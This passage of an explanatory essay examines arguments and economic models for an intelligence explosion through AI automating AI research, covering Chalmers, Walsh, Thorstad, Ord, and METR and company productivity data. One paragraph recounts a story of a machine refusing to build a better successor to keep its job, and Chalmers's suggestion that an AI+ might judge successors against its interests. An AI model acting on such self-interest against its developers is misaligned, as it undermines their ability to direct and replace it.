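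The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is a more detailed version of Good's. The first AI+ is better at designing AI than the people who designed it, so it can design a better AI than the best they could design. Since their best includes the AI+ itself, it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same. But a whole company designs a modern model, and an AI+ that is better at designing AI than any single person might not be better than the company.

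The improvements could also shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers therefore adds a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer can design. Chalmers's argument doesn't require the thesis to hold forever or for every kind of AI, and a hundred generations of one suitable kind might be enough. The process needn't start at the human level, since a less intelligent system that could improve itself would eventually pass through AI and AI+.

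### What happens if the gains shrink

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the values are 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on. After n generations the value is 1.1^n, which eventually exceeds any finite number. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an illustration, a series that starts at the human level reaches it in 49 generations.

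The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, considers the case in which each gain is only half the previous one. If intelligence starts at 1 and the first gain is 0.5, it rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, reaching 2 − (1/2)^n after n generations. The machine improves itself forever but never doubles its intelligence. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. If the halving continues, intelligence levels off only about 21 percent above its starting point.

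However, shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answers Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms shrink toward zero, yet the total grows without limit.

| Generations after the first machine | 10 percent gains | Halving gains | Harmonic series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
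| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.999 | 3.02 |
| 50 | 117.39 | just under 2 | 4.52 |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but the point doesn't help the case for ASI much. The harmonic series takes more than 10^43 generations to reach 100, which even at one generation per second is far longer than the universe has existed. Growth with a limit could still produce an ASI if the limit were high enough. How far growth gets in a realistic number of generations matters more than whether it has a limit.

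The machine with 10 percent gains is behind both of the others after four generations but far ahead after 50. Someone who saw only the early generations would have predicted the wrong leader. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses more general mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode.

### Where the argument needs a scale

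All these calculations assume that intelligence can be measured in numbers whose ratios are meaningful. Some parts of Chalmers's argument need only a ranking, since a system counts as an AI+ if it ranks above the most intelligent human. But calling a system "10 percent more intelligent" requires meaningful ratios, which even the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales lack. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, increases it by 36 percent. *Levels of AGI* ranks "expert" above "competent", but a percentage difference between them would be meaningless.

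Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 on a test. Each generation after the first gains 10 percent, as the proportionality thesis requires. If we rescore them on a logarithmic scale that adds one point for every 10 percent, they get 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are now 100, 50 and 33 percent, so the thesis fails even though the machines and their order haven't changed.

Chalmers recognizes this difficulty and mentions logarithmic scales. He responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive idea of intelligence. That rules out silly measures, but intuition doesn't help much in deciding whether one model is twice as intelligent as another or only 1.2 times as intelligent.

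Some conclusions do hold after a change of scale. Ord points out that if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so switching between those two scales cannot turn endless growth into a plateau. Switching to a scale with a maximum can do so. For example, if a system makes one mistake in 10 tasks and its successors make one in 100 and one in 1,000, the number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time and could grow forever. The success rate, however, rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent and can never pass 100. Even an infinite number of tasks per mistake would only mean that the system was perfectly reliable at those tasks, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

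Chalmers also tries to do without a measure of intelligence altogether. He replaces it with two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. He defines the terms as follows:

- G *measures* a capacity if a system with more of the capacity always has a higher value of G.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G among all the systems that x is able to create.
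- G is *self-amplifying*, starting from people, if people can create a system with more G than they have and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G among its descendants. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G high enough to guarantee it.

If people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 1.1, that system can build one with a G of at least 1.21, and the series continues without limit. H also grows without limit, because G loosely tracks H.

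This removes the assumption that there is a single thing called intelligence, which is a real gain, but it still requires ratios. G measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, but it is self-amplifying only if the ratios between its values are right. The four machines above would therefore count as self-amplifying on only one of the two scales, even if the test were a programming test. Relabeling can also work in the opposite direction. Walsh's machines with scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 could be relabeled 1, 2, 4 and 8 without changing their order, and the doubling could continue forever as long as the scale didn't have to include a machine better than all of them. Chalmers suggests that one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", but finding such a correspondence was the original problem.

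The best way to fix the idea is to choose a G with natural units, such as speed. If a system finishes the same piece of AI research in half the time, it is twice as fast whether we measure in hours or minutes. Speed leaves out quality, but "10 percent" would have a definite meaning.

H raises a separate problem, because ASI must exceed people in virtually all domains. An explosion in programming ability would produce an extraordinary programmer, but that alone wouldn't be ASI. Chalmers admits that programming ability may not correlate with wisdom or happiness, though he thinks a better designer might at least be better at creating systems with those qualities. Ord is more doubtful about current methods. Much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, and performance may plateau in domains without such answers. Even unlimited effective compute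 might then leave a system worse than people at some things.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains the reason in more detail. A system can generate endless changes to itself, but it needs an independent way to tell which ones are improvements. Games have rules for this, and mathematics has proof checkers. In broader self-improvement, the evaluator may need to improve too, and the system could count agreement with itself as success. This is a serious objection to closed loops, in which AI both makes the changes and judges them. It is less serious where AI can run experiments, because the results can correct its judgments.

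### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and images by 2016, but this hadn't improved the method of training them. People had improved that method themselves, with difficulty. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is better than people in every domain, so it must be better at AI research too. That is true by definition, but like Good's argument, it doesn't apply to an AGI that isn't yet superintelligent. Yampolskiy rates this objection as probably the strongest of Walsh's six.

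Walsh's evidence is dated, but his distinction is still a good one. Ord lists cases in which AI has already contributed to AI research, from finding better optimization algorithms for training networks in 2016 to helping write the code of new systems and running experiments to improve them in 2026. People were still involved in all of these cases, so they show that AI can help with the research but not yet that it can do it without people.

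A second objection comes from Walsh, who sees no reason why runaway growth in intelligence should begin just when machines pass the human level. He also asks whether the tipping point is supposed to be the average person's intelligence or the smartest person's. Yampolskiy answers with the Church-Turing thesis, that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute the same things as a universal computer. But a laptop with enough memory is also universal and doesn't design better laptops, so universality alone cannot show that humans are at a tipping point. If the human level is arbitrary, as Ben Goertzel says, there is no more reason to expect progress to speed up there than to stop there.

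Walsh also argues that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The processor is a better example than the dog, but a faster one could recognize speech only because somebody has already written the program. Speed helps a system that has the right method, and it may help a good researcher find a new method sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that a new method exists.

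The remaining objections are about limits. Physics limits every machine, some problems have no general solution, and others would take any computer too long. Yampolskiy replies that the physical limits may be too far away to matter and that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve the unsolvable. He seems right, since ASI only has to exceed people, who face the same limits. Nearer limits are a stronger objection. Ord mentions that training data may be missing a lot of information, especially what people never put into words, and that the best possible neural network might still be far below the best possible AI. An intelligence explosion could stop at one of these limits long before it reached those set by physics.

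In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. His six objections are to runaway growth, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that ASI will follow AGI.

### How strong a claim needs defending

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also focuses on growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, resources and physical laws constrain growth, and large increases in computing power have brought only modest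 gains in performance.

Thorstad's favorite example of the danger of extrapolating growth is the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Genewein and colleagues likewise call sustained hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date, a strong assumption, because friction in natural systems usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve.

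Thorstad is also right that Chalmers offers little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main example is that a relatively small difference in design capacity, between Turing and an average human, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And it isn't clear why the difference between Turing and the average person should count as small.

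His evidence on performance is weaker. Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But the chess and Go gains are measured in Elo ratings, and Ord explains that these are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential on the basic scale. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the chess and Go results can't settle the matter for either side. This objection doesn't apply to Thorstad's figures for tasks that don't use Elo ratings, such as weather prediction.

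Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt infinite growth, but they still allow a lot of finite growth. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, so the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If AI research were like that, a decade's work could take as little as a year. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Without an agreed scale for measuring the distance from AGI to ASI, nobody knows whether it is small or many orders of magnitude.

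In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for safety while the objections to it are much less convincing. They also use data on machine learning to defend the strong version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds rapid, dangerous changes in AI's abilities credible.

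When Cameron Kirk-Giannini presented the work online, a reader objected that running two AI systems in parallel isn't the same as hiring two different researchers with their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked people to imagine a machine that duplicates a talented engineer called Ava. The copies start with the same ideas and training, but they can retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires ordinary engineers has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree with each other. This is a fair worry about large numbers of copies, though the reader accepted that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion.

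Copying gives AGI a route to ASI without any individual system becoming more intelligent. The example also improves on Good's remark about doubling the cost. If an AGI were as good as Ava at AI research, its owners could run as many copies of it as their computers could handle.

Argument alone can establish that there will be ASI if AI can do AI research, the gains stay large enough for enough generations and carry over to other abilities, and nothing interferes. It can also show that some inferences are bad, such as the one from diminishing returns to a plateau just above the human level. But the size of the gains depends on facts about AI research that nobody can work out from the concept of intelligence.

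### Choosing to stop

Even a sound argument of this kind wouldn't make ASI inevitable, because its conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or machines that could create better AI don't want to or others stop them. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. The philosopher Jesse Prinz considers disaster the most serious problem for the argument, since human life may end long before any singularity.

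OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were defeaters of this kind, at least while they lasted. They show that a leading developer can stop for a time even when it is able to continue, but not that it would stop for long or that its competitors would stop too. A pause changes when ASI might arrive, but only an indefinite halt by everyone who could build it would prevent it.

The usual reply is that competition makes such a halt impossible. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not prevent the development of AI+, despite its risks, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Ord describes how this pressure would increase if AI speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months can then turn into a much larger gap in capability, so falling behind even briefly becomes more dangerous.

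But the reply from competition is only a prediction about what people will do. Competition gives each competitor a reason to continue as long as the others do, but that doesn't show they couldn't all agree to stop, particularly if they all came to see the result as a danger to themselves. There are also many options between full speed and a permanent ban. Ord mentions limits on monthly increases in capability, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement. Chalmers reasonably doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, but his doubt doesn't show that prevention must fail.

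The machines might also choose not to build better ones. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this would be much of an obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself with new equipment instead. Chalmers takes the possibility more seriously. He suggests that people might design an AI+ not to want successors, or that it might conclude that creating them was against its interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create better AI could restart the process, but earlier ones might be able to stop it.

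## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The arguments of Good and Chalmers leave open how much each generation of AI would improve on the last. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how fast a technology improves when earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. Several groups have applied economists' equations to AI research and tried to estimate their parameters.

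These models specify an ability to do research, which avoids the dispute over what AGI means. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that an AI can fully replace human AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe AI research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A system could meet either standard without matching an educated adult at everything else, and the results don't depend on whether it is called AGI.

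### The standard model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work one gets from a fixed amount of computing power. In a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, research improves A at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
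- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them end up doing the same things.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a given team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β = 0.5, the team's yearly percentage halves each time A quadruples.
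- δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research.

With human researchers, R depends on hiring, and if β is above zero the growth rate of A falls unless R keeps rising. AI researchers change this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. If C is the computing power available to run AI researchers, then R = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

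If the hardware stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k, and the model becomes dA/dt = k × A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Ord sets out this derivation, and several recent papers use some form of it.

If r is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. The percentage rises as A grows if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Since r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, progress accelerates if the extra AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research.

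Suppose k = 1 per year, A starts at 1, and λ = 0.8. For any r other than 1, the solution is A(t) = (1 − (r − 1) × t)^(−1/(r−1)), where t is in years. If β = 0.5, then r = 1.3, and the expression in the outer brackets is 1 − 0.3t, which reaches zero after about 3.3 years. At that point A is infinite. If β = 0.9, then r = 0.9, and A grows about 18-fold in the same 3.3 years but never becomes infinite.

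| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 21 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2,154 | 20 | 14 |
| 3.3 | 4.6 million | 27 | 17 |

After one year the three curves are still close together, and measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to tell 2.6 from 3.3.

A real process would hit some physical or practical limit before A became infinite, though the equation could still describe the growth well until then. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows at what point such limits would start to slow automated AI research.

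The slow curve, with r = 0.9, grows more slowly than an exponential, but A would still pass 1,000 after ten years if nothing else interfered. These figures assume that k = 1, so they aren't forecasts, but they show that gains can be very large even without an explosion.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, these industries have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. This means β in the equation is well above zero.

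This finding doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, though Thorstad and others often cite it as evidence against one. In the AI model, better software supplies more researchers, so growth can accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as β stays below λ. Agriculture lacks this feedback because a better crop doesn't supply more plant breeders.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is easier to measure than either number alone. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When both have been growing steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, though the two numbers differ. In the examples above, r = 1.3 goes with a ratio of 1.6, and r = 0.9 with a ratio of 0.89.

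*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of the ratio. Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. For computer vision, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2 and Ho and Whitfill's is 1.26. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the highest of these at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which did much to establish this approach, puts the ratio between 1 and 4.

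Most of these figures are above 1, which is some evidence that fully automated AI research would accelerate. But the ranges for chess and vision extend below 1, and all the estimates come from periods in which people did most of the research and computing power was growing. Eth and Davidson also start by assuming that AI research is already fully automated, so their result doesn't show how AI would reach that point.

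### How long each generation takes

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains in determining whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

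If r is again 1.3, but each generation takes a year and A stays the same until the new model is ready, A grows from 1 to 2 after one year, 4.5 after two, 11 after three and 35 after four. The yearly growth rate rises every year, from 100 percent to more than 200, so growth is faster than exponential. But A is still finite after four years, whereas in the continuous version it became infinite after 3.3.

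The same holds for any fixed generation time, however large the gains, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For A to become infinite by some date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then. If the generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, A would never become infinite, because the total time would be the harmonic series, which grows without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would shrink quickly enough, since they add up to two years.

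Even without generations, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), and A grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord thinks continuous models would seldom produce such growth, because a little extra duplication or difficulty would prevent it. But when generations take time, growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite is the normal case.

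In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a simple model of an intelligence explosion in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

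The model assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the computers. If building new chips always took at least three months, the first four doublings would still be finished after three years and nine months. But every later doubling would also take three months, so computers would become 16 times faster each year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks something similar is plausible for AI. In his account, growth speeds up while AI takes over more of the research and shortens the loop, settles into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffolding, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord suggests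 that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, A measures how many AI researchers the hardware can run, and each one is as capable as the first. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion, and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but it is a lower bound only if the additional copies can do the additional research.

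In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so replaces the single pool of research effort with a range of tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. AI can then improve in capability, by doing a larger share of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work with the same hardware on tasks it can already do.

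The two aren't interchangeable. If efficiency rises and capability doesn't, AI finishes its own tasks ever more cheaply while everyone waits for people to do the rest. The most research that people and AI together could do, with unlimited AI labor, is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do. σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If σ = 0, extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another, and automating 90 percent of tasks raises output at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times the output of people alone. Bottlenecks can therefore be either severe or almost irrelevant for a long time, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

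If capability rises and efficiency doesn't, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion on fixed hardware therefore requires two conditions:

- Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the amount of AI labor that the hardware supplies.
- Each doubling of cumulative research effort must also more than double the maximum output that the remaining human tasks allow.

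Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth, about 2.5-fold, divided by the logarithm of research staff's yearly growth, about 2.4-fold.

The capability estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It is derived less directly because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Based on the distribution of task lengths in METR's data, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60 percent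 of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and excludes the rest, which came from more computing power.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of the simulations.

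The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, but 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Three of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines imply that efficiency improves between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues, is only about 9 percent a year. They found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on models getting larger, and the estimate counts only the gains that didn't. If that figure applied to research on fixed hardware, the returns would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to build them. With fixed hardware, researchers might have found other methods.

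The model leaves out several things that could matter as much as the inputs it includes. It counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments and for training new models. AI never does all of the research in the model, so the model is unsuitable for studying full automation. It would treat an AI with far better judgment than any person about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient at that task. The data also cover different periods, with staff numbers mostly from late 2022 onwards and the main efficiency figure from April 2024 to November 2025.

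### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If the number of these experiments can't increase, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might also design better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu express this disagreement as an elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor. If it is above 1, labor can replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be possible on fixed hardware. If it is below 1, the hardware caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be below zero, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

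The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If total computing power is what matters, this pattern suggests that the companies replaced labor with computing power as it became cheaper, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above 1.

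The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if labor can't replace them. The estimate is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

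Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. The data include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used one-third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but a fraction that changed over time would. They acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant.

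An experiment could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the teams' progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### How long a task AI can complete

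METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how much work AI can do without help. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human times. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

By this measure, progress has been fast and has sped up. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Anthropic's June 2026 essay on its own use of AI, *When AI builds itself*, illustrates the trend with Claude models. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about 90 minutes, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks.

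However, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is for a success rate of 50 percent, so one can't leave the model alone for 12 hours and expect a correct result. At 80 percent, its horizon was only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data. The 12-hour figure also has a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 5.9 hours at 50 percent and 66 minutes at 80 percent, so the 50 percent horizon doubled between the two models while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. With such wide intervals, this could be chance. But Tadepalli assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, as they did in METR's original study, and the capability estimate would fall if the 80 percent horizon grew more slowly.

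The best models have also become too good for the tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR needs much longer ones. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, METR could only say that the horizon was at least 16 hours. As of early October, METR's last logged update was from May 8, so the series stopped well before GPT-6 Astra.

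Time horizons can show that AI is completing longer tasks of certain kinds, but not how much faster AI research goes as a result. They would also be a poor measure of superintelligence, because a model with an infinite horizon might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another model might do far harder tasks of the same kind. Ord's point about the number of tasks per mistake applies here too.

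### Trials, surveys and company records

A randomized trial is the most direct way to test whether AI speeds up real work, because it randomly assigns who uses AI for which task. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers and found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them less productive. The result was influential because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it applied to particular people and to tools that are now obsolete, so it is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026.

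Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in METR's follow-up survey, published in May 2026, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The tools had improved a great deal in the meantime, but the two results aren't directly comparable because people's own estimates may still be too high. Cunningham and colleagues want trials that compare successive models, because forecasting an intelligence explosion requires knowing how much each improvement in AI adds to research.

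AI companies have better access to the relevant work, and two of them published internal figures in 2026. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat lower.

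Some of Anthropic's tests compare AI with people directly. In one, Claude is given a program that trains a small model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman performance at a real part of AI research, but someone else had already set the goal and the scoring method. The original program also had a lot of room for improvement, so full-sized training runs are unlikely to become 52 times faster.

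Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment by selecting 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asking Claude what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Because the 129 moments were selected for the researchers' mistakes, the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. The improvement between models is more informative.

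Anthropic has also had a group of Claude agents run a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. Their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

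OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The first figure measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they discover. The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so AI can't be credited with the whole increase. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

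Both companies expect overall progress to speed up less than individual activities do. When Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became a bottleneck. The companies also have an interest in seeming to be ahead, and outsiders can't check the figures. An Anthropic project by Favaro and Wright produced the kind of data that would help. It sorts the company's AI research into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. The ratings measure something close to the share of automated tasks in Tadepalli's model, but Tadepalli couldn't use them because Anthropic published only the totals.

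### How large a speed-up would sustain itself

Even a large speed-up needn't lead to an intelligence explosion. If AI made research four times faster and the multiple stayed at four, progress would be faster, but AI wouldn't keep accelerating it. AI would keep accelerating progress only if each improvement in AI added enough research effort to produce the next improvement sooner.

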